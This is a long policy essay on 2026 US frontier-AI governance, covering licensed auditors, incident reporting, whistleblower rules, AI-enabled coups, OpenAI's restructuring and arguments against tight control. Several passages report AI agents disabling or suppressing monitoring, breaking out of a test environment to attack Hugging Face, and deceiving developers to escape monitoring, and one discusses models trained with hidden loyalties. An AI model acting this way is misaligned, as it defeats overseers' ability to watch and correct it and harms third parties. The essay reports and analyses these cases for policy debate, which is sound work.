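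The Great American AI Act draft would give auditors less access than news reports have suggested. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) described "full access" to a company's records, staff and systems. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, developers could impose reasonable security measures and limit access to protect trade secrets. The FRONTIER Act also allows security measures, but they must be narrow, and the verifier's report must describe any important limit on the verifier's access.

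The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure for following up a verifier's findings. The verifier sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot edit it first. Within 14 days, the developer must tell the verifier how it will respond to each recommendation. The verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether the response is adequate, and the developer must send this opinion to the government within 30 days of receiving the original report. Officials can also see the unredacted report and the evidence behind it.

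Anthropic's draft would require less of evaluators. They would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. If an evaluator found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, it would have 72 hours after finishing its assessment to tell the department. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, has since said that the company will revise the text to clarify that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators. His statement appears in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, a critical post by thezvi.

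Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any version that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

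States are also considering different designs. Virginia has ordered a study of licensed verifiers, and a proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would require independent evaluations every four months. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic has broken with other large technology companies over the proposal.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

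An auditor can miss things, so the laws include two other sources of information. One is the reports that developers must file on critical safety incidents. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Illinois version. Developers have 72 hours to report once they have learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, or 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must state when the incident happened, why it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can file reports too. Every three months, large developers must normally also send the state a summary of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risks from internal use.

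The definition of an incident determines how early developers must warn the government. In Illinois, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights, that clause would not require the developer to tell the state until somebody was hurt. The FRONTIER Act would count the theft itself. Both texts also count a model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring, if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

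A developer can avoid reporting some incidents by not looking for them, because the reporting deadline starts only when it learns the facts. Employees may notice incidents that managers would rather ignore. Illinois bars developers from punishing safety staff who report a violation or a serious danger to the public, and from using contracts to silence them. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem, and brief officers and directors every quarter, except those the report implicates. Staff who do not trust the channel can call the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline.

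These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, which might exclude an engineer who comes across a falsified test result by chance. The Illinois law also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation for reporting violations in good faith, which may protect some employees outside that group. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

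Federal whistleblower protection could be broader, covering contractors as well as employees, under the Great American AI Act draft. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back, with double back pay and damages, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft. But the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act lists no whistleblower section. Passing that bill alone would give auditors federal powers without adding protection for the employees best placed to correct them.

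### Who pays the auditor

Critics object that auditors will depend on the companies they audit. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both forbid auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and forbid payment that depends on the audit's result. These rules stop crude bribery, but a developer can still replace a strict auditor the following year, so an auditor who wants the next contract has a reason to be lenient.

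Nonprofits also depend on developers, though less directly. METR has received computing credits from AI companies for its research, and in its early pilots it could see only what those companies agreed to show. A legal right of access would reduce this dependence, because an auditor would no longer need to stay on good terms with a company to keep getting information.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the model of licensed verifiers and promotes it to lawmakers, expects competition to improve auditing. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. Competing verifiers could keep improving their methods, and the government would revoke the licences of those that did poor work. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) made a similar case for the June draft, calling private organisations "inherently more agile than a federal regulator".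 But if developers choose their verifiers, verifiers may compete by being lenient, so the model depends heavily on the government's willingness to revoke licences.

The FRONTIER Act gives verifiers a reason to be strict. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had assessed turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. The government could also order another assessment, apparently from a different verifier, to check a verifier's findings. Verifiers would have to disclose their funding, and the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on their independence.

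The bill weakens these incentives by protecting verifiers from almost all lawsuits. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only over a death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The protection may be necessary, since few firms would accept work that could expose them to billions of dollars in claims. But it leaves the loss of a licence, which comes after the harm, as the main penalty for careless work.

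### Finding enough skilled auditors

Few organisations could do these audits today. The law firm Latham & Watkins warns that financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience or enough independence. It suggests that companies experienced in cybersecurity audits could learn the other skills they need before the Illinois requirement starts in 2028.

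The FRONTIER Act would let a verifier subcontract specialised work, such as testing a model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens, while remaining responsible for the whole assessment. It would also delay the audit requirement until at least a year after the government licenses the first verifier able to take on a client. This avoids requiring developers to hire verifiers before any are available, but a shortage of verifiers would also postpone the assessments.

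Funding is starting to arrive. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, for work including risk assessments and investigations of AI incidents. It has also published a plan for such investigations, which sets out the questions outside researchers should answer and the access they might need. But more funding won't quickly increase the number of people who understand both frontier models and auditing, and the developers are trying to hire many of them.

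### Audits that arrive too late

A yearly audit can leave a violation undiscovered for most of a year, and a developer might release several models in that time. Neither Illinois nor the FRONTIER Act requires an auditor's approval before a release. The federal system would also be slow to start. If the FRONTIER Act became law in January 2027 and officials used the full 180 days to write the licensing rules, the largest developers might not need to hire a verifier until mid-2028. The first report could then arrive as late as January 2029.

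Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight starts too late unless companies keep records as they work and verification is truly independent. The FRONTIER Act requires developers to keep assessment reports and supporting materials for at least five years, but its audit clauses don't list the everyday records that staff must create. Regulators could fill that gap when they write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, for example by requiring dated logs of every dangerous-capability test.

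The bill would speed up the later checks. Verifiers would assess the largest developers continuously, and would have to file an extra report within seven days of concluding that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. The government could also order an assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident.

Even a prompt warning may not get a problem fixed. The FRONTIER Act would fine the largest developers for failing to answer a verifier's recommendations, but its penalty clause does not cover a developer that answers on time and declines to follow them. Under the bill, the government could suspend a model only if a catastrophe was imminent. Fathom supports the bill but wants officials to be able to make companies fix weaknesses sooner.

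## The case for limiting the power of AI companies and governments

Chip licensing and audits both leave somebody in charge of the most capable models, and supporters of a third view worry most about those people. A chief executive or president who lawfully controls the models could use them to escape the limits set by elections, courts and legislatures, and after that no rule on AI would bind whoever held power.

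Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a state, including an established democracy.

### How AI could replace a leader's supporters

A leader who gives an unlawful order needs soldiers to carry it out and officials to organise it. They can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, several commanders refused orders. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says their refusal probably prevented a greater catastrophe.

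Davidson and colleagues assume that AI systems will become able to do the jobs of soldiers and civil servants. O'Keefe (2026) argues in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* that this matters because soldiers and civil servants have their own duty to obey the law and lack many of the president's legal protections, while an AI system has no fear of prison and no reputation to protect. One system could also do the work of a whole department, and so do more harm than a single corrupt official. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values* adds that AI seems to weaken two informal checks on national security officials, namely leaks and tensions between agencies.

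Replacing staff with AI systems helps a plotter only if those systems are loyal to the plotter. That loyalty could be open, for example if a president ordered that military AI systems follow the commander-in-chief's instructions without exception. It could also be hidden. Someone with enough control over a model's training might make it secretly loyal to them, and the model would behave normally until it had a chance to help them. If the army and several agencies bought the same model, they would all be using AI with the same hidden loyalty.

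The remaining premise is that only one group has access to the model. If the model were better than human experts at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, that group might gather power for months before anyone else had the means to respond.

A coup does not require all of these conditions. A head of government already commands an army, so openly loyal machines could be enough. A company's leader would probably need hidden loyalties in systems that the army buys, or a long period of exclusive access. Making models more reliable does not remove the danger, because, as Forethought points out, a model that faithfully serves its user will also serve a user who is planning a coup.

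Lesser abuses would need less advanced AI. O'Keefe describes a system that combines camera footage, mortgage applications and purchased data, looks for possible crimes and recommends prosecutions. It would probably uncover thousands of real offences. A government could use it to prosecute opponents while sparing allies, and the defendants would struggle to prove that prosecutors had singled them out.

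### Why internal use matters

Developers can use a model internally for months before release, and the internal version may be easier to misuse. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company deliberately omits or removes safeguards while it trains and experiments with models. Testers need a version that does not refuse requests, but an executive could misuse that version.

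The company can run many copies of the model at once. Suppose the model uses 100 billion of its weights for each word fragment it writes, which takes about 200 billion operations. An H100 running at a tenth of its peak rate could write 500 fragments a second, enough for ten copies writing 50 a second each. The 10,000 H100s that could complete a threshold-sized training run in four months could then run about 100,000 copies continuously. The company's leaders could direct all of them without hiring anyone who might object.

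They could also put those copies to work on the next model. OpenAI has predicted that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, according to *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026). Christiano, a safety researcher, thinks it could take from several months to several years. He adds that six months of fully automated research could bring more algorithmic progress than the past decade or so. If he is right, a company with a small lead could soon have models far beyond anything its rivals or the government could use.

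The state laws' duties on internal use cover only catastrophic risks. An executive who used an unreleased model to plan a lobbying campaign or search for compromising facts about a regulator would probably not cause harm on that scale, so those duties would not apply.

Companies' own safety commitments may also be weaker for models used internally. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, compared two of OpenAI's safety frameworks. The older one, the Preparedness Framework, covers internally deployed models. The newer one, published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and EU law, largely covers models that outsiders use, and it is the one that OpenAI can be penalized for breaching in California.

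### Disclosure, shared consent and shared access

Illinois will require risk summaries, but a fuller disclosure would list every highly capable internal model, who may use it, which safeguards those people can switch off and how much computing power each project uses. A regulator could then ask about a project that used, say, a tenth of a company's chips and that only the chief executive could explain. After several AI agents escaped their test environments in 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI called for greater visibility into internal deployments and said companies' voluntary reports had been insufficient, according to the institute.

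Disclosure alone won't stop an executive who is willing to lie, but a rule requiring several people's consent could make the abuse itself harder. Before anyone could run a model without safeguards or alter its training, the company's systems would require approval from, for example, three of five people in different departments. An executive would then need accomplices again. The rule would fail if the executive had appointed all five approvers, so some should answer to somebody else. It would also fail if the executive could order an engineer to bypass the software. Forethought suggests similar rules for autonomous weapons, and a cap on how much autonomous force any one person can command.

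Overseers also need records. Forethought wants the US government to log its use of AI comprehensively and treat the logs as federal records. Other AI systems would search the logs for suspicious behaviour and alert a court or a congressional committee. AI systems could be easier to audit than human officials because they leave a written trail as they work. Government contracts commonly forbid AI companies to keep the data, so the companies often cannot check what agencies do with their models. The executive branch would therefore hold the logs, and Congress would need a legal right to see them.

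To remedy exclusive access, Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers let several institutions use their best models, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If Congress and the courts had the same models as the president, their staff could examine the executive's plans about as quickly as the executive produced them. A recent executive order partly does the opposite by giving some parts of the US government up to 30 days with new models before other trusted partners get them. As with auditors' access, sharing raises the risk of theft, so supporters generally want to share the use of a model but not its weights.

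### Models that refuse unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (2025), an article by O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI agents in high-stakes roles, above all in government, should refuse to break the law even if their users order them to. This is meant to restore the check that humans provide when they refuse illegal orders. The article contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would hurt their boss, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because a traffic stop might expose the cargo.

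To make AI agents follow the law, O'Keefe and colleagues rely on models' ability to read statutes and court decisions, and to consult lawyers in hard cases, rather than on programmers translating each law into code, as earlier scholars imagined. Suppose an official tells an agent to freeze an opposition party's bank accounts. The agent would search for a legal power to do so, find none and refuse. It would give most weight to core constitutional, criminal and tort law, and could take some legal risk where the law is unclear. A government agency would have to show that a system follows the law before using it. Lawsuits after the fact are a weak safeguard against government misuse because legal immunity often protects officials and the state.

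O'Keefe concedes that clever systems will find gaps in the law, and that exploiting a gap is legal by definition. Contracts that allow "all lawful use" raise a similar problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does "all lawful use" of AI mean?* (2026) warns that a use can be legal and still lack adequate civil liberties protections or technical safety standards. Strict obedience also carries a danger. Scholars at a 2025 workshop hosted by the Institute for Law & AI discussed "perfect enforcement", in which machines leave no room for the leniency that people now show.

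Training AI to follow the law may not hold either. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Anyone who controls the weights could also retrain a model to stop refusing. Law-following AI therefore needs a rule that requires consent for changes to the model, because otherwise it would constrain everyone except the person in charge.

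### Approval by Congress

O'Keefe would fill some of the gaps in the law by having Congress examine particular AI systems, much as the Senate examines nominees for senior posts:

1. Congress lists "Protected Use Cases", which might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments at home. It bans AI in them by default.
2. It exempts lower-risk tools, such as narrow AI systems, and pays agencies to develop and test prototypes.
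3. The president proposes a specific system and sends Congress its technical description, safeguards, test results, authorised users and permitted purposes.
4. Congress negotiates changes, perhaps adding an expiry date or regular reports, and votes on an ordinary bill.
5. If the bill becomes law, the agency may deploy that system. Congress can allow routine updates in advance while forbidding riskier uses.

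Officials who wilfully broke the ban, and suppliers who wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties. But federal prosecutors answer to the president, so the penalties would deter an agency acting on its own more than they would deter the White House. Suppliers might still hesitate to help the White House, since a later administration could prosecute them.

Congress is gridlocked and knows little about AI, as O'Keefe acknowledges. He proposes a Congressional AI Research Office with separate majority and minority staff and secure computers for testing classified systems. The office would give Congress more expertise but would not resolve the gridlock. If AI were banned from these functions by default, a Congress that could not agree would leave the ban in place, and agencies would be tempted to describe real operations as "testing". Forethought worries about slower adoption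 too, because a democracy also has to survive foreign competition. It prefers safeguards that reduce capability only slightly, and suggests attaching rules to the defence and intelligence bills that Congress has to pass each year.

### OpenAI's restructuring conditions

The best-documented check on a company's leaders came from charity law. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware oversee its charitable assets. They could have objected when OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. According to an earlier update from Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's first plan would have left a separate nonprofit devoted to philanthropy, with no explicit role in AI safety.

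In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that its nonprofit would appoint the company's directors and could remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company but can attend all of its board meetings.

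The state also gained ways to keep monitoring the company. Senior executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or mission, and the state can hire experts to review such changes at the nonprofit's expense. These terms do not let the attorney general veto a change, though the office could challenge one in court. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware News, 2025) reports that Delaware obtained similar commitments, including notice of significant governance changes.

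Critics doubted the arrangement from the start. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because it had never visibly imposed its values on the business. There is now some evidence against this view, as the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a 2026 trial that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice and that the company had not resisted. However, Not For Private Gain, which reports this testimony, found no public sign that the nonprofit had any dedicated staff to oversee the company, and the committee's members serve part-time.

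The boards still overlap heavily. The memorandum required a second director who serves only the nonprofit, and OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, appointed Christiano in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so they have to supervise themselves.

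The committee's authority over internal use is also uncertain. The memorandum covers "model development and deployment", which ought to include unreleased models, but OpenAI has not said publicly what it counts as a safety or security decision. For example, nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee reviewed the company's Pentagon contract. It is unclear whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs that appeared before OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026.

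Attorneys general got these terms only because OpenAI had charitable assets and needed their agreement. They would have no such leverage over a developer founded as an ordinary company. Some employees have tried to build checks inside their companies. *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, written for Google, proposes a seven-seat review body. The division that sells cloud services would hold two seats, staff would withdraw from decisions on their own deals, and the body could delay a contract for at most ten days. It would be better at catching bad contracts than at restraining a determined chief executive, who could abolish it.

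### Which premises have evidence

Governments are using far more AI, but there is little evidence that it has replaced people who could refuse an order. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government*, the US government disclosed 3,611 active or planned uses in April 2026, 70% more than the Biden administration's last list. Anthropic's Claude was reportedly used in the American raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and to help with targeting in Iran. In these cases AI assisted an organisation full of people. An army would have to automate much more of its work before a leader could do without soldiers.

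No public evidence shows that anyone has planted a hidden loyalty in a deployed model. OpenAI's trouble with its agents suggests that a company that misses its models' misbehaviour might also miss a planted loyalty, but also that a plotter could not rely on a model that misbehaves. Open loyalty is easier to imagine, because it takes only an order and no rule against it. According to Forethought, only a Defense Department directive governs American autonomous weapons, and the department could rescind it at any time. No specific rules cover general-purpose AI in the military.

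The premise of exclusive access has the most support, since Anthropic kept Mythos from nearly everyone. But such leads have been short so far, and several companies compete at the frontier, so a plotter with a three-month lead would soon face opponents with comparable AI. The premise becomes much more worrying if automated research lets the leader extend its lead, which is why Christiano's forecast matters so much to this argument.

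### Whether stronger enforcement adds to the danger

Strict controls on AI could help a would-be autocrat. If a government licensed only two or three developers, the autocrat would need fewer accomplices. If the government could switch off chips remotely, it could disable its rivals' systems and keep its own running. Tight secrecy that protects model weights from theft also hides the models from legislators. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have written that the future is safer if power is "broadly distributed". However, OpenAI profits from wide release, and releasing one model doesn't give others access to the stronger one it still keeps internal.

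Supporters of strong enforcement reply that weak government leaves power with company leaders whom nobody elected. Just Security proposes licences for the largest training runs and a regulator that can test a model and pause its release. The regulator could do this without holding the weights, so it could stop a model but not use one. A president could still abuse the power to stop models by blocking companies that displease the White House. Courts offer some protection. In March 2026, for example, a federal judge temporarily sided with Anthropic in a dispute with the Defense Department.

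Just Security proposes that the regulator step in only when a developer wants to release a model broadly, not during training or testing. This limits what an abusive government could do with the pause power, but a company could also avoid the regulator's test by keeping its best model to itself.

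## The case against relying on tight control

Chip controls, audits and limits on concentrated power all need governments that can hold AI developers to strict rules. Sceptics make three arguments against relying on such control. The first is that controls will become easier to evade as powerful AI gets cheaper and spreads. The second is that controls that do work will restrict liberty too much and entrench the largest companies. The third is that preparing society to withstand misuse will prevent more harm than trying to keep powerful models away from people. These arguments don't depend on each other, so a civil libertarian could reject the first and oppose chip monitoring because they expect it to work very well.

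### Why control may not last

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) called fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted" and likely to fail. At the time, she headed the research arm of Cohere, an AI developer, which drew on her essay in a briefing for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds*.

A compute threshold is based on the assumption that models trained with more compute are more dangerous. Hooker argues that this link is weak and keeps changing, because better data and training methods let small models overtake large ones. Aya 23, a model with 8 billion weights, easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer during use, which adds nothing to its training compute. Since researchers are bad at predicting which abilities appear at which size, nobody can show that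 10^26 operations is a better threshold than a higher or lower figure.

Hooker would replace the fixed number with a set percentage of each year's models. Regulators would rank the models on an index that combines compute with other measures, such as tests of biological knowledge, and the rule would cover those at the top. If developers released 200 models in a year and the rule covered the top 5%, it would apply to ten. This would keep up with progress, but a developer might not know during training whether its model would count, and the rule would cover the same share of models even if the other 95% became dangerous.

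Defenders of thresholds concede much of this. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes them as an imperfect tool, to be used alongside others such as tests of a model's abilities. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that the seriousness of a badly placed threshold depends on what the rule requires above it. If a company only has to register its model, a mistake means some unnecessary paperwork, but a mistake that stops the company from deploying the model is much more serious. The state laws are mostly closer to registration, so Hooker's objection is weaker against them than it would be against a licence for training. The objection still matters for any dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

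In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extend the argument from thresholds to control in general. They reject "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences and bans on open-weight models. Many organisations already publish their code, data and training methods, and each improvement in chips or algorithms lets more organisations build a capable model.

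*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, estimates that models anyone can use are at most a few months behind the frontier. Denying a country chips therefore does little to keep dangerous abilities from an attacker, who can download a model someone else trained. Sastry and colleagues themselves expect cheaper training to erode many of their proposed controls. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a government determined to maintain control would need increasingly severe measures.

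### What monitoring would cost in privacy

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers report foreign customers who train large models capable of aiding cyberattacks. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, points out that the draft did not explain how anyone would judge a model's abilities. Providers cannot judge them from chip-hours, because a harmless model can be as large as a dangerous one. A provider might have to look at the customer's data, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers encrypt data so that the provider cannot read it. To read that data, the provider would need to build a way around its own encryption.

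President Trump revoked one of the two orders behind the proposal a year later, but any rule that requires a cloud company to judge its customers' models would raise the same problem. Lu argues that the government can probably demand figures on processing power and training time, because the Constitution gives weaker protection to business records that a customer has shared with a provider. It probably cannot force open encrypted data, because that could be an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment. Ordering a company to write decryption tools would probably violate the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it.

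Courts have not settled the last point. In 2016 the FBI demanded Apple's help to get into a terrorism suspect's iPhone, but it hired someone else to break into the phone before the court heard the dispute (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024, *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*).

Lu argues that most of the cloud checks proposed by supporters of chip governance would be lawful, since they do not require reading a customer's data. The threat to privacy grows if governments try to fix the weakness in training thresholds by monitoring how people use models. Ansari (2026) warns in *Beyond Training* that checks on individual queries intrude on users much more directly than checks on training runs. Monitoring training affects a few large companies, while monitoring queries could reveal what millions of people ask about their health or their politics.

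### What the Constitution allows

A rule that requires approval before a developer releases a model or a researcher publishes a method could be a "prior restraint", a restriction that blocks speech before it happens. Courts treat these restraints with great suspicion. The main precedent is from the 1990s, when the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to share his encryption program, Snuffle. Courts accepted that source code could be protected speech, but the case never reached the Supreme Court.

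Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect judges to give First Amendment protection to a model's algorithms but not its weights. According to an article in Lawfare, the difference is that people use source code to explain ideas to each other, while weights only instruct a machine. Mark and Scher think a licensing system for models would probably survive in court even if the First Amendment did apply, provided that Congress authorised it and developers had fair procedures for challenging decisions. They worry more that agencies write rules too slowly to keep up with AI.

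Secrecy rules for AI research, similar to those for nuclear weapons, would be much harder to defend. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher favour restricting dangerous AI and consider such secrecy sound policy, so their doubts about its legality are unlikely to come from hostility to regulation.

Even disclosure rules are being challenged in court. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data, arguing that it violates the company's free-speech rights. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law for the time being because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). xAI appealed. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all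 AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling on appeal could also threaten the frontier laws in California, Illinois and New York. Such a ruling would hurt many opponents of tight control too, since Narayanan and Kapoor count transparency rules among the things that make a society resilient.

### Right-to-compute laws

Montana wrote the liberty objection into law in April 2025. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) allows state and local governments to restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only if the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This standard resembles the strictest test that American courts apply to limits on speech. The Act defines "computing resources" broadly, including both sensors and algorithms.

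The act lists some interests that would justify a restriction, including fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisances from data centres. Catastrophic risk is not listed, but the list is not exhaustive, so Montana could still argue that a licence for large training runs met the test. The act does not override federal law, so export controls and any future federal licence would still apply in Montana.

Supporters say the burden of proof belongs with the government. The Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* also says Montana requires a shutdown mechanism for AI, but the enacted text does not. It requires organisations that use AI to control critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy.

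The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for state lawmakers, now promotes a version of the act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026). Progress elsewhere has been slow. New Hampshire's bill went to further study, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026), and a similar measure in Idaho failed in committee. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* observes that these laws came at a convenient time for the corporations racing to build data centres.

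### Power for regulators and large companies

The council's toolkit also warns that broad licensing could keep new companies out of the market. Suppose meeting a licence's conditions costs $5 million a year. A company with $500 million in revenue would spend 1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $10 million would spend half. The state laws mostly avoid this problem through their revenue threshold, but a licence based only on training compute would not.

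Narayanan and Kapoor see a security risk in a market with few developers. If thousands of products run on the same model, one flaw exposes them all, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines running Microsoft Windows. Safety research would also suffer, because only those companies' staff could study the best models closely. Sastry and colleagues are also concerned about centralised control.

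The power to license could also grow. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters whether they would stop at open-weight models, at every new release, or at the movement of researchers between countries. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who released some. Courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The comparison is a fair warning about overreach, but encryption mostly protects the people who use it, while a model that finds security flaws is as useful to attackers as to defenders.

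### What governments would do instead

Resilience is a society's capacity to withstand harm and keep functioning. Narayanan and Kapoor favour it partly because they think AI will spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did, with people still in control. But they also want policies that would help if this prediction is wrong. Most of the policies they list would do so: protecting the free press, funding research on risks, hiring technical experts into government, building early warning systems, and requiring incident reports.

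They also want more competition and more open models, so that defenders everywhere have good AI. They admit that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and they want governments to be ready to change course. Changing course would be difficult, since nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

Kapoor and Narayanan's model for cybersecurity is the response to the early internet worms, when software companies paid outsiders to report flaws, tested their products automatically and released fixes faster. Free tools have long found flaws at a scale no human could match, and they helped defenders more than attackers because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan want similar help, now with AI, for hospitals, schools, power grids and small government agencies. The precedent is encouraging but incomplete, because the older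 tools mostly left people to work out how to exploit a flaw, whereas Claude Mythos Preview could reportedly do that too.

Biological attacks offer more places to intervene, because an attacker who gets instructions from a model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments could have suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials, and pay trusted experts to look for gaps in these defences. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* adds protection that works against any pathogen, such as better masks and cleaner indoor air. Zaremba writes for the OpenAI Foundation, which was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants.

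OpenAI's leaders make a broader case for spreading AI widely. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) call for a "resilience ecosystem" and compare it to the seat belts, crash tests and driving licences that made cars safe enough for general use. Several of those are compulsory, so the analogy supports regulation at least as well as it supports wide release. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* notes that an earlier statement by Altman on distributing power emphasised people's access to AI rather than competition among the companies that provide it. Power could be distributed in that sense even if everyone rented AI from OpenAI.

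People who cause harm would answer to ordinary law. Breaking into a hospital's network is a crime whether or not AI wrote the code, and so is fraud that a chatbot carries out on someone's behalf. Since January 2026, defendants in California cannot escape liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). California's November suit against OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, reported by the Los Angeles Times, invokes public nuisance and unfair business practices, neither of which was invented for AI. But the state did not sue until four months after the attack, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that liability works poorly when nobody can prove what caused the harm.

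### Irreversible harm and borrowed time

Some harms leave no chance to recover. Mark and Scher note that the United States created its aviation regulator after a mid-air collision in 1956 and reformed its banks after the financial crisis. A society can learn from disasters like these because it survives them. Mark and Scher doubt that a society could adapt to an AI system more intelligent than people.

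Narayanan and Kapoor regard that danger as speculative, partly because people would trust an AI system with important jobs only after it had proved reliable in minor ones. The Hugging Face attack weakens this argument, because OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment even though nobody had given them an important job. But the attack caused no catastrophe, so it also fits the view that societies can absorb shocks and correct their mistakes.

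The case for resilience does not depend entirely on AI being a normal technology. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical post on LessWrong, rejects that premise but suggests that resilience policies may be right anyway, because slowing defenders down would be especially dangerous if attackers were gaining unusual powers.

Resilience needs enforcement too. If one DNA supplier skips its checks to save money, an attacker will buy from that supplier. An attacker could also split an order among several honest suppliers, as a developer could split a training run among cloud providers. Governments would need inspections, shared records and penalties, which companies could try to evade. Zaremba accepts the general point, crediting the safety of electricity to independent testing and industry codes as well as public investment.

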